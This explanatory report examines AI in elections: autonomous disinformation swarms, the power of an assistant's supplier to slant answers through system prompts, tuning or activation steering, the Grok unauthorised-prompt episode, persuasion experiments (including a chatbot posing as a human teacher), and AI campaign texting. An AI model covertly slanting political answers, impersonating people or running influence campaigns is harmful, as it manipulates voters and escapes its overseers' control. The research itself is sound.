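### From writing aid to swarm

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, the October 2026 paper on Africa, uses a four-level ladder to separate what investigators have documented from what is still a projection. At the first level, people use AI to write, translate or vary their messages. At the second, many accounts keep distinct identities, but people still largely direct them. At the third, agents change their messages and targets in response to feedback, with less supervision. At the fourth, which the paper treats as speculative, agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals.

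The Kenyan tweets belong on the first level, and the networks of fake accounts aimed at Malaysia and the Muslim Brotherhood fit the second. The Bangladeshi operation ran with little human oversight, but it produced fixed batches of stories and had no reported way of learning from its audience. The Iranian opposition network came closer to the third level in some respects, since its shared agent had long-term memory and could produce content without a person directing every session, though a committee still approved the output. None of the 15 operations, as the companies describe them, clearly has all five properties of a swarm.

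The Africa paper predicts that hybrid operations will come first, with people supplying local knowledge and trusted accounts while AI supplies volume and translation. Ethiopia already has much of the human part in its government-organised "media army", paid influencers, and supporters abroad who repeat official messages. Language models perform worse in many African languages than in English, which makes it harder both to run a fully automated campaign in those languages and to detect one with software.

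Reach is also limited, since only 36 per cent of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74 per cent worldwide. Radio remained the most widely used source of news in the 38 African countries surveyed by the research network Afrobarometer. Yet the people who are online include many of the journalists, politicians and teachers who shape national debate. A radio presenter who mistakes a fake majority for public opinion may repeat the claim to listeners who have never seen the accounts behind it and may never see an online correction.

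## The view that control of a widely used assistant is the greater danger

Someone running a swarm has to create thousands of accounts and find readers for them, while the company behind a popular assistant already has readers. A woman who asks the assistant about a rash in the morning and a ballot measure in the evening gets answers written for her alone, so she may well think of it as a private adviser. But it is also a mass medium, since one change to its model or instructions reaches every user.

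### One model behind millions of answers

Developers shape an assistant's politics in training, whether they mean to or not. They start with a base model, which has only learned to continue text, then tune it on examples of good answers and people's ratings of its replies. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared three models' answers to policy questions from a large US election survey before and after this tuning. The untuned models mostly scored near the middle of a scale on which strong Democrats average about −3 and strong Republicans about +4. After tuning, all three answered much like strong Democrats.

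A company can change an assistant much faster by editing its system prompt than by retraining it. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the company places before every conversation and that users rarely see. The company can also change the form of the answers. According to the States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections*, Google's AI search began giving bare lists of links instead of written summaries around 2 February 2026, and the change seemed more pronounced for election questions than for others.

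Engineers can even intervene inside the model. *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) identifies a single direction in the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, that corresponds to partisan language. Pushing the activity along that direction reliably reversed the model's stance and led it to mention politicians and institutions that fit the new stance. Larger models may spread the same feature over several layers, which could make it harder to find.

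A newspaper's owner has comparable power over its editorial line, but critics can see that line on the front page. An assistant's editorial line exists only as a pattern across millions of differently worded answers, and no single user sees enough of them to recognise it.

### The Grok episode

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about baseball or a streaming service. Musk had often posted about the subject. xAI soon said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

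One edit was enough to steer the assistant, and xAI said the company's leaders hadn't approved it. An employee or an intruder may therefore be able to steer an assistant, as well as the firm itself. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) warn in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that as people come to rely on AI for political advice, a malicious actor who gained control of a popular system could use it to run a mass persuasion campaign.

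The edit was also clumsy, and users noticed within hours because the replies were public and unrelated to the questions. If the instruction had applied only when someone asked about South Africa in a private chat, each user would have received a relevant answer and had nothing to compare it with. Nobody knows whether any of Grok's replies changed a reader's mind.

### Equal access and the supplier's advantage

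*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, compares AI with champion debaters and professional fundraisers and considers who would gain from such a skilled persuader. Companies, campaigns and governments that can afford the best systems and already spend heavily on influence seem most likely to gain. If access became cheap, small charities and grassroots groups might gain instead. Even if every campaign had the same access, the supplier could decide which positions its models will argue for.

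Suppose two campaigns fight a referendum on rent control, and each pays the same price for the same model to talk to a million undecided voters. At first the model persuades 10 per cent of the voters it talks to on behalf of either side, so neither gains an advantage. The supplier then adjusts it to persuade 10 per cent for one side and 7 per cent for the other. The favoured campaign now gains 100,000 voters and its rival 70,000. The rival may never find out, because its chatbot still seems to work well. It would notice much more easily if the model refused outright to argue its side.

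Chen, Kalla and Le's experiments suggest that such an adjustment is feasible. In their first study, every model argued its assigned side in every conversation, so refusals gave neither side an advantage. But OpenAI's GPT-4.1 shifted opinions by about 13 percentage points when told to rely on information, compared with 17 when told only to persuade. The same instruction made the other three models slightly more persuasive. A supplier that wanted to handicap one side could look for instructions that make a model less persuasive without making it refuse.

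An assistant's supplier would have less power if campaigns could build their own persuasive systems. According to the London School of Economics, Hackenburg and others warned in an earlier paper that privileged access to training techniques could concentrate power. They added that even groups with little computing power might use those techniques to make highly persuasive systems. A campaign could then leave an unfair supplier, but an extremist group could also avoid the supplier's safeguards.

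### When everyone has the same adviser

A supplier doesn't need to favour anyone for its assistant to affect an election. Imagine a thousand advisers, each serving an equal share of the voters. Each adviser leans towards one party or the other by a random amount, with an average of zero and a standard deviation (the typical distance from that average) of 5 points. If the leans are independent, the average lean across all the advisers has a standard deviation of

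5 / √1000 ≈ 0.16 points

Suppose a thousand advisers each advise an equal share of the electorate, and their political leans are independent, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. Across the whole electorate, the left and right leans almost cancel out. If the advisers all use one model instead, and pass on a lean drawn from the same distribution, nothing cancels and the standard deviation stays at 5 points. If the leans follow a bell curve, the chance that the average advice to the electorate is off by more than 2 points rises from practically zero to about 69 per cent.

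Each voter faces the same risk in both cases, because each has only one adviser and that adviser's lean varies just as much. Testing how far an assistant might mislead a single user would therefore miss the difference between the cases.

Real markets lie between these extremes. For independent models, the standard deviation is 5 times the square root of the sum of the squared market shares.

| Who advises the voters | Standard deviation of the average lean |
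|---|---|
| A thousand independent advisers | 0.16 points |
| Four independent models with equal shares | 2.5 points |
| Four independent models with shares of 60, 20, 10 and 10 per cent | 3.2 points |
| One model | 5 points |

Competition helps less if the rivals all lean the same way, because their leans don't cancel out. Aldahoul and colleagues gave the election survey to 41 models, and every one scored on the Democratic side of the scale, although xAI's models were the most conservative on average. The result depends on the test, though. When the researchers asked models to vote on bills from Congress, the answers covered nearly the whole range between the two parties.

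The same model also doesn't necessarily affect everyone in the same way, because an assistant may adapt to each user. If it tells both left-wing and right-wing users that they are right, it could make both groups more certain without changing the average opinion.

### Influence without an instruction to persuade

In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) tested whether voters adopt a model's political leaning. During the contest between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, 695 registered US voters each had five exchanges about the candidates' policies with one of three models, none of which had been instructed to persuade. Average support for Biden rose from 50.8 to 52.4 on a 100-point scale, and his lead in the simulated vote widened from 0.7 to 4.6 points. The lead grew more than the average because some participants had been exactly undecided, so a small shift was enough to make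 them Biden voters.

Chatbot users' support for Biden was 1.5 to 2.3 points higher, depending on the model, than that of a control group of 240 people who wrote down their own political thoughts instead of talking to a model. This design can't show that the models' political lean caused the shift. The estimated difference was largest for GPT-4, the least pro-Biden of the three models. Llama-3, the most pro-Biden, raised Biden's support among Trump supporters by less than one point, while GPT-4 raised it by more than three. Some Trump supporters complained of bias and ended up backing Trump more strongly, so an obvious lean may be less persuasive than a subtle one.

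Later studies found influence in less partisan exchanges. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which chatbots' summaries answering simple questions about history shifted readers' social and political opinions. This can happen even when the summaries are accurate, according to Dolan (2026). Any short account of a strike or a war has to leave out most of the facts, and the choice of what to include can favour one side. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint by Yousefi and Madsen, on chatbots not instructed to persuade, as further evidence that ordinary conversations can change political views.

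*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 336 people decided how to change US defence spending with a chatbot's help. For some participants, the researchers chose a chatbot that framed the subject around particular values, without open partisanship or misinformation. These participants made significantly different choices from those with a neutral chatbot.

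The strongest evidence against accidental influence comes from Aldahoul and colleagues, who separated deliberate steering from a model's ordinary behaviour. Voters discussed a policy issue with a model, which in some conversations had been told to argue one side. Across all conversations, voters moved an average of 3.5 points towards the model's measured position. Telling the model to argue one side shifted attitudes by more than 10 points relative to conversations without that instruction. The researchers detected no effect in the conversations without it, and the margin of error was narrow enough to rule out the smallest effect they had decided in advance to treat as meaningful.

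The two results could both be right, since the experiments used different models, and Potter and colleagues asked about candidates while Aldahoul and colleagues asked about policies. Even so, the later experiment suggests that the lean a model happens to acquire in training is a fairly small danger and that a company's hidden instruction could be a much larger one. Steering worked about as well on people who followed the news or knew language models well as on others, although people moved less when the model argued against their own party.

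### Voting advice in the 2026 midterms

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the US midterm elections of November 2026 may have been the first in which voters used AI in meaningful numbers. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. The chatbot said it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could compare the candidates on criteria he chose. In an example from the Los Angeles mayoral primary, however, Claude recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass.

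About half of American adults use chatbots, and 42 per cent of those users search for information with them, according to Pew Research Center figures cited by NPR. Political use is less common. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports that 15 per cent of 1,892 registered voters polled in May planned to get political information from chatbots. If half of that 15 per cent used the same assistant in an electorate of 100 million, an instruction to the assistant that changed the minds of one per cent of its users would affect 75,000 voters.

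How often people ask is less certain. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* gives an estimate of 650,000 political questions a week from Evertune, an AI-marketing company with an interest in a high figure. Yet 15 per cent of registered voters is more than 20 million people. The estimate works out to less than one question a week for every 30 of them, so either most of them seldom ask or the estimate is too low.

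Several groups tested the answers:

- Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36 per cent of the answers about elections contained a factual error, as Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports.
- A review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides found basic errors at rates as high as 48 per cent, according to Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*.
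- The States United Democracy Center (2026) examined nearly 1,000 answers about elections and found that they directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

Forum AI also reported that 90 per cent of election answers failed in some way. As the newsletter Anchor Change explains, that figure counts answers that showed a clear partisan lean or cited a foreign state-controlled outlet, as well as answers with errors.

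Frequent errors make a chatbot a poor guide, but they give its supplier power over an election result only if they favour one side. If a chatbot gives supporters of both parties the same wrong registration deadline, some people may lose their vote while the margin between the parties hardly changes. The error would affect the outcome more if one party's voters relied more on chatbots. Caucus AI found that young voters and voters of color were the most likely to plan to use them.

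Johnson thought ChatGPT was "kind of a people pleaser". Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might select material that reinforces what a user already thinks, leaving the user more confident without having learned much. But the models of 2024 didn't agree with all users equally. In Potter and colleagues' experiment, 42 Biden supporters said the model had mostly agreed with them, compared with six Trump supporters.

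### Could users escape a biased assistant?

Users who notice and dislike an assistant's political bias can switch to a rival in seconds, and rivals have a commercial reason to publicise the bias, but users may not notice it themselves. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether the listener felt lied to (a correlation of 0.05). Switching may also mean giving up an assistant that remembers months of conversation. Some voters never choose an assistant. Caucus AI expects a much larger part of the electorate to encounter AI election information in Google's search results.

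Competition protects users best when one company departs sharply from the others, as xAI did in May 2025. Two users who compare answers from different assistants might notice that kind of change, but they would be less likely to notice a slant shared by the whole industry or a small change on a single subject.

Several of a supplier's employees might have to know about a hidden instruction, and any of them could leak it. The supplier could then lose customers who use the assistant for work unrelated to politics. These risks make a long campaign of manipulation hard to sustain, but an instruction added in the last week before an election would have to stay secret for only a few days.

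A shared assistant may also be better than what it replaces. Much political advocacy is already selective or misleading, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, so the assistant should be compared with the leaflets, advertisements and posts that voters would otherwise have seen. They cite a 2026 study by Luettgau and colleagues, which found that conversations with AI increased political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet. The developer of a shared model can also correct a mistake for every user at once, while a thousand separate advisers would each have to learn of it.

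The best case for that benefit comes from Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, which describes an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas during the 2024 election. Some used an AI voter guide that drew on data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan election website, and the others used whatever source they preferred. Those who used the guide chose candidates who matched their policy views more closely and reported less hostility towards the other party. The guide's makers had limited it to carefully selected information. The error rates in the 2026 tests suggest that voters who put the same questions to a general-purpose chatbot might not do as well.

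## The view that attention limits both kinds of persuasion

Voters in the Stanford experiment used the AI guide because researchers asked them to, but campaigns and propagandists have to find people willing to pay attention. Sceptics about AI persuasion think most attempts fail at that stage. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* calls attention the "main bottleneck" for AI-made misinformation, because a false story about a candidate has to compete with other news and entertainment for people's time. Early forecasts were far more alarming. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review of the evidence on AI and elections, cites one that predicted a "tech-enabled Armageddon".

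### Exposure varies more than persuasiveness

The sceptics' main argument comes from *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* by Ben Tappin, who studies political persuasion. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones.

Suppose a typical post reaches 1,000 people and changes one person's mind. A gifted writer, human or AI, might triple that effect and change three minds. If a celebrity instead shares the original post with 100,000 people, it changes a hundred minds. Real differences in exposure can be even larger. In the Rybar case, the most viewed tweet had more than 2,600 times as many views as the least viewed.

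Tappin's reasoning still gives reason to worry about popular assistants, because they already have an audience. It suggests that a slight bias in such an assistant is more concerning than a very persuasive campaign chatbot that few people open.

Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) reach a similar position in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*. They expect most people to keep consuming little political news, AI to mostly reinforce existing habits, and lasting changes in public opinion to remain hard to produce at scale. They make two exceptions, which are that AI makes it easier for groups with few resources to produce content and monitor people, and that governments that control AI development may build their preferred narratives into the technology. The second exception is close to the fear about whoever controls a popular assistant.

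### What earlier campaigns achieved

Political advertising has small effects even on people who have to watch it. During the 2016 US presidential campaign, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 real advertisements in 59 experiments with about 34,000 people, and published the results in 2020. On average, an advertisement moved a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale.

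A small average effect can result from large effects that cancel out, for example if an attack advertisement pleases one party and angers the other. Coppock and colleagues looked for this but found similarly small effects among Democrats, Republicans and independents, for attack and promotional advertisements, and inside and outside the battleground states.

Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's 2018 review of 49 field experiments found that campaign contact had minimal effects on how people voted in general elections. *On or off topic?*, a study of targeted political advertisements, attributes such results to overload, in which voters have heard so many competing arguments by election day that one more message does little.

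The 2016 Russian campaign on Twitter was also limited because it reached mostly the same few people. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) matched the survey answers of nearly 1,500 American Twitter users to the posts in their timelines. One per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of exposure to the Russian accounts. Those users were mainly strong Republicans, who could move little further towards the candidate the campaign favoured. Users also saw far more posts from American politicians and news organisations than from the Russian accounts. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. The study covered one platform and didn't assign exposure at random, so it can't rule out a small effect or one that spread by other routes.

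Some newer evidence points the other way. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) argues that researchers have concentrated on average effects and neglected the groups that campaigns target. It cites a large field experiment in which social media campaigns had no average effect on turnout but affected particular subgroups. Coppock and colleagues compared broad groups, such as parties and types of state, so their result doesn't rule out stronger effects on a narrow group. Suppression also needs less persuasion than most campaigning, since a voter can stay home without changing her mind about either candidate.

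### What it costs to start a conversation

Most experiments on AI persuasion pay people to take part, which avoids the problem of getting their attention. Chen and colleagues tried to account for that problem. They first compared a chatbot with a video in two survey experiments, then spent money to find people who would talk to the chatbot.

The first experiment took place in December 2024, with 5,198 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The policy question was whether immigrants in the country illegally should pay the lower, in-state tuition at state colleges. One group watched an unrelated video, and a second watched a three-minute video in which a teacher described talented students who couldn't afford college because of their immigration status. The researchers chose the teacher's video because it had worked unusually well in an earlier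 study.

The other two groups talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which said it was an AI in one group and claimed to be Nicole, a teacher in El Paso, in the other. Its instructions, which drew on research into door-to-door canvassing, told it to write simply, keep each reply under about 60 words, ask for the person's views, acknowledge emotions and change approach if an argument failed. A typical conversation had about 100 words from the participant and 260 from the chatbot.

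The chatbot and the video worked about equally well. On a five-point scale of support for immigrants' access to college benefits, the chatbot raised the average by 0.36 points and the video by 0.35. Five weeks later, the gains were 0.21 and 0.20. Presenting the chatbot as a human teacher made no detectable difference.

A three-minute video is much longer than most campaign advertisements, so the second experiment used real advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds. It had 5,267 participants, used a newer model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and covered three policies, one of them conservative.

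| Position argued | Rise in support after the chatbot | Rise in support after the advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Against a $15 minimum wage | 12.5 points | 9.7 points |
| For in-state tuition regardless of immigration status | 20.3 points | 19.1 points |
| For transgender people's choice of restroom | 6.0 points | 9.8 points |

Across the three policies, the chatbot and the advertisements changed almost the same share of people from opposed or neutral to supportive. On the full five-point scale, the advertisements did slightly better. These results may be out of date, since Chen, Kalla and Le later found that newer models outperformed campaign advertisements.

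Chen and colleagues then tried three ways of getting people to talk to the chatbot. In February 2025 they ran advertisements for it on Meta's platforms. The advertisements reached 14,523 accounts and drew 650 clicks, but only 55 people typed anything to the chatbot. In March they offered a $1 gift card, and 248 people took the survey, but in 59 per cent of the conversations the user typed nothing. Finally, they hired people on Prolific.

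The researchers assumed that each conversation had a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, so 20 conversations would win one vote. Running the model cost about five cents per conversation, and nearly all the money went on finding people to talk to.

| Recruitment method | Spending on recruitment | Conversations | Cost per conversation | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisements | $199.74 | 55 | $3.68 | $74 |
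| Meta advertisements with a $1 reward | $264.35 | 102 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | Included in the next column | Not applicable | $2.39 | $48 |

The 102 conversations in the second row include some in which the user made only one remark. Counting only the 73 users who made at least two would raise the cost to about $73 per vote.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues priced a YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip. Campaign professionals told them that such advertisements had cost about $50 per thousand views in the 2024 election, far above the $2.70 to $8.10 in Google's own figures. The researchers used the higher price and arrived at $100 per vote. The study came out as a preprint in 2025 and in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* in 2026. The published range for chatbots is almost unchanged, at $48 to $75, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*

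### Is the chatbot really cheaper?

The $100 figure depends almost entirely on an assumption about how much of the effect measured in a survey would remain if people saw the video as an advertisement. Someone required to watch a video in a survey and told to pay attention will probably respond more than someone waiting for a music clip to start. Chen and colleagues therefore asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a 16-point survey effect would remain one day after people saw the same video as a YouTube advertisement. Their answers ranged from 1 to 60 per cent, with a median of 14 per cent.

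The researchers chose the lowest answer. They gave two reasons: field experiments usually find tiny effects, and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. A lasting effect of 5 points then shrinks to 0.05 points, or one vote for every 2,000 views. At five cents a view:

$0.05 / (0.05 × 0.01) = $100 per vote

With the median expert's answer instead:

$0.05 / (0.05 × 0.14) ≈ $7 per vote

With the highest answer, it would be less than $2. The chatbot costs less than the advertisement only if the advertisement keeps less than about 2 per cent of its survey effect, and at least half the experts expected the advertisement to keep many times that.

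The researchers made no such cut for the chatbot. They assumed that it would work as well on people who clicked a Meta advertisement as on paid survey participants, and they acknowledge that this could exaggerate its power. In their transcripts, people recruited through Meta engaged less than people on Prolific, which is a reason to doubt the assumption. Hedrih adds that participants knew they were in a scientific study, which may have made the chatbot seem more neutral. A real campaign's chatbot wouldn't have that advantage.

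If both methods lost the same share of their effect, the ratio of their costs would stay the same. Without any reduction, the advertisement costs $1 per vote and the chatbot $48 to $74. Reducing both equally is probably too harsh on the chatbot, though, because someone who types four replies must be paying some attention, while a YouTube viewer can look away until the advertisement ends. A fair estimate probably lies between the two cases, which would make the chatbot somewhere between 7 and 74 times as expensive per vote as the advertisement.

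Better persuasion alone would be unlikely to close that gap. At $2.39 per conversation, a chatbot would need a lasting effect of about 33 points to match an advertisement at $7 per vote. With its current 5-point effect, it would match the advertisement if the cost of a conversation fell to about 36 cents. The lower cost looks more plausible than the larger effect, because most of the present cost is recruitment, which a campaign could avoid if people were already talking to its chatbot.

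Other parts of the calculation are uncertain but matter less to the comparison. The 5-point effect is rounded, and the paper's appendix gives about 7 points for the tuition question alone. Using 7 would cut every cost by the same proportion. The experts estimated an effect after one day, but the researchers applied the experts' discount to an effect that had already faded for five weeks. This may count some of the fading twice and make the advertisement look weaker than it is.

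The word "vote" also overstates the result, since the experiments measured opinions about policies. The presidential advertisements that Coppock and colleagues tested moved people far less than the tuition advertisement, which moved them 19 points. So neither $7 nor $48 is a realistic price for a vote in a presidential election, although the ratio between them may still be informative.

The paper's estimates of total reach need the same correction. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would win about 5,500 votes. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and win 21,000 votes. The Meta estimate starts from the 8,253 people who saw the offer of a reward, 73 of whom had a conversation with at least two replies. If 130 million American adults saw the same offer, about 1.1 million would have such a conversation and 57,000 would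 change their vote. That estimate may be too high, because the advertisements came from a university, and people respond more readily to universities than to other sponsors.

Chen and colleagues conclude that chatbots are harder to scale, although the Meta total, which is based on reaching three times as many people, is larger than the YouTube total. Per million people reached, the two methods win similar numbers of votes, about 440 for Meta and 500 for YouTube. If YouTube advertisements keep 14 per cent of their effect, they win 7,000 votes per million, and the conclusion about scale is much better supported.

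### When the campaign texts first

In 2026, many US campaigns began using a language model to answer voters' replies to ordinary text messages. This is one-to-one persuasion on a mass scale, and voters don't have to visit a chatbot's website first. Republican strategist Eric Wilson told NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) that in almost all cases a person writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over once the voter responds.

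Convos, one of the companies that sell the service, worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and about 50 in the first half of 2026, according to its chief executive. The company wants to replace texts that contain a block of information and a link with open-ended conversations, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, Ace Parsi, who used the technology even though he was "personally pretty against AI". The article also reports that such systems can hold thousands of conversations in a day and that some of them try to change voters' minds.

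The best-documented case is Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court election. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that Defend Our Courts, a Democratic-aligned group, hired Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. The message introduced a virtual assistant and invited questions about Chris Taylor, the liberal candidate. The assistant had information on her voting history and policy positions. According to Deseret News (2026), the campaign texted more than a million voters and had more than 10,000 conversations in under three weeks, or about one conversation for every hundred people texted.

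Vector Political, another vendor, gave NPR similar totals of 2.5 million texts in the first half of 2026 and 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one conversation per hundred texts. It also said that 5 to 10 per cent of people reply. If each text went to a different person, that would mean at least 125,000 replies, several times the number of conversations. The company may be counting only longer exchanges as conversations. It says 10 to 20 per cent of those who respond exchange ten or more texts, which would roughly fit the number of conversations it reported.

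In *AI Is Changing What Campaigns Should Expect From Voter Outreach*, Convos co-founder Andrew Missey (2026) illustrates the workload that AI can take on with a campaign that sends 100,000 texts and has to handle 20,000 replies. His own company's results in Wisconsin fell far short of that. He is right that volunteers could never answer so many people at once. But when only one person in a hundred starts a conversation, voters' lack of interest in talking is a bigger obstacle than a shortage of volunteers.

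One in a hundred is also close to the rate in Chen and colleagues' experiment with rewards, where 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement had a real exchange. On these figures, voters invited by text aren't much more likely to accept than people who see an advertisement. The table uses the same assumed 5-point effect for each kind of conversation.

| Method | Share who have a conversation | Votes changed per million people reached |
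|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement that keeps 1% of its survey effect | None needed | 500 |
| YouTube advertisement that keeps 14% | None needed | 7,000 |
| Meta advertisement with a $1 reward | 0.9% | About 440 |
| AI texting at the Wisconsin rate | About 1% | About 500 |

Taylor won by a large margin, so 500 votes would have made no difference. They might matter in a closer race, since George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. Texting also doesn't look especially cheap. At an assumed three cents per text, a hundred texts and one chatbot session would cost $3.05, or about $61 per vote, which is within the range Chen and colleagues found for other methods.

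The real effect could be larger or smaller than 5 points. Undecided voters may be easier to move, but voters who answer a text about a court election may already have made up their minds. The vendors' figures don't show the size of the effect, because they count texts and conversations and don't compare voters who received texts with similar voters who didn't. Vendors also have an interest in sounding successful, and their clients rarely want to discuss the technology in public.

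AI may lower the cost of getting voters' attention in less visible ways. Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground's California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026) describes a congressional campaign whose two engineers built their own software for canvassing and phone calls. The campaign made 1.5 million calls at roughly a quarter of the usual cost per call. Higher Ground Labs invests in campaign technology for the left, so this figure also comes from an interested party. If other campaigns can repeat the result, AI could increase persuasion by helping people reach more voters, even if no voter talks to a chatbot.

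### A field test

A randomised trial inside a real texting campaign could show who is right about mass one-to-one persuasion, but the obvious design may need too many people. It would text a random half of a voter list and later compare how the two halves voted. If one person in a hundred has a conversation and it moves them by 5 points, the average effect across everyone texted is only 0.05 points. Detecting that reliably would take about 16 million people in each group, and Wisconsin has fewer than six million residents.

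A better trial would text everyone and randomise only those who reply. The chatbot would try to persuade half of them and help the other half find their polling place. Some weeks later, a pollster with no visible link to the campaign would ask both halves how they had voted. About 1,600 answers from each half would be enough to detect a 5-point difference. If one in five people answered the pollster, the campaign would need around 16,000 conversations, and so about 1.6 million texts. Vector Political says it sent more than that in the first half of 2026.

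The trial should measure votes as well as opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Tappin and his co-authors tested conversational AI on 14,779 people and found that it could get them to sign real petitions and give money to charity. But its effects on attitudes didn't predict its effects on behaviour. A campaign that chose its chatbot by its effect on survey answers might therefore choose the wrong one, and a researcher who measured only opinions might overestimate or underestimate the danger.

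If the effect among people who reply is near 5 points and the share who reply stays near 1 per cent, attention is the main limit, as the sceptics expect. An effect of 30 or 40 points that lasted until election day would support those who fear private conversation, even at the same reply rate. A rise in the reply rate to the 20 per cent in Missey's illustration would also count against the sceptics. With a 5-point effect, texting would then change 10,000 votes per million people, more than the median expert estimates for the YouTube advertisement.

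A texting trial can't settle the question for a general-purpose assistant, because its users start the conversations themselves. The six chatbot services that Chen and colleagues list had an estimated 121 million daily users in March 2025. The company behind each service would have to run the experiment, with its users' consent. It could randomly assign users to get either written summaries or plain links in answer to election questions, then ask both groups how they voted. Google appears to have switched from one to the other in February 2026. Even a difference of half a percentage point would mean 5,000 votes for every million users, and the company would not have had to buy their attention.

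## How much more a conversation persuades than a single message, and for how long

Experiments that pay people to talk to a chatbot show what happens once people are listening, but not how hard it is to get their attention. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults took part, and the conversations covered 707 political positions and used 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, exchanged between two and ten messages with a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The average conversation lasted nine minutes.

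An effect of 10 points on such a scale means that average agreement ended 10 points higher than in the control group, not that one person in ten changed sides.

### Conversation against a fixed text

Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word persuasive message from a model instead of talking to it. GPT-4o's message raised agreement by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it raised agreement by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, a larger model, the message raised agreement by 6.9 points and a conversation by 3.6 more. Conversations were therefore about 50% more persuasive than messages. This advantage is clear, but much smaller than Rosenberg's comparison of buckshot with heat-seeking missiles suggests.

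The experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the model's ability to react, because a nine-minute conversation also takes longer than reading 200 words and leaves room for more arguments. A cleaner test would show some participants replies the model wrote to somebody else. They would see as many words and arguments as people in a real conversation, but the replies wouldn't be responding to their own objections.

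However, in two American experiments, neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic message (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*). A difference of three points is easy to miss in a small sample, and Hackenburg and colleagues had an unusually large sample.

A short text is also a weak baseline for judging a conversation. The chatbot in Chen and colleagues' earlier study was only as persuasive as a good video, but Chen, Kalla and Le found in August 2025 that four newer models were more persuasive than campaign advertisements. Both studies asked about the same policies and measured how much the share of people who took the persuader's side increased.

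| Position argued | Chatbot, earlier study | Advertisement, earlier study | Chatbots, August 2025 | Advertisement, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For in-state tuition regardless of immigration status | 20.3 points | 19.1 points | 20.3 points | 13.5 points |
| Against a $15 minimum wage | 12.5 points | 9.7 points | 13.6 points | 5.9 points (adjusted from the earlier study) |

Chen, Kalla and Le attribute the change to more capable models. Their figures give little support for this, because the chatbots did about as well as before and the advertisements did worse. The minimum-wage advertisement didn't run in August because a technical fault showed participants a blank page, so the researchers reweighted the earlier result to match the new sample. The tuition comparison is sounder because participants were randomly assigned to see the advertisement or talk to a chatbot. It shows that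 the chatbots beat that advertisement among those participants, but not that chatbots had become more persuasive since the earlier study.

The choice of model also mattered. In a second experiment in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted 16.7 per cent of participants' opinions about the minimum wage, while Grok 4 shifted 10.7 per cent.

### Voters in three countries

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change voters' opinions of candidates, which tend to be firmer than their opinions of policies. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), 2,306 US citizens talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. The researchers ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.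 Argyle (2025), in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, puts the total at more than 5,800 people across the three countries.

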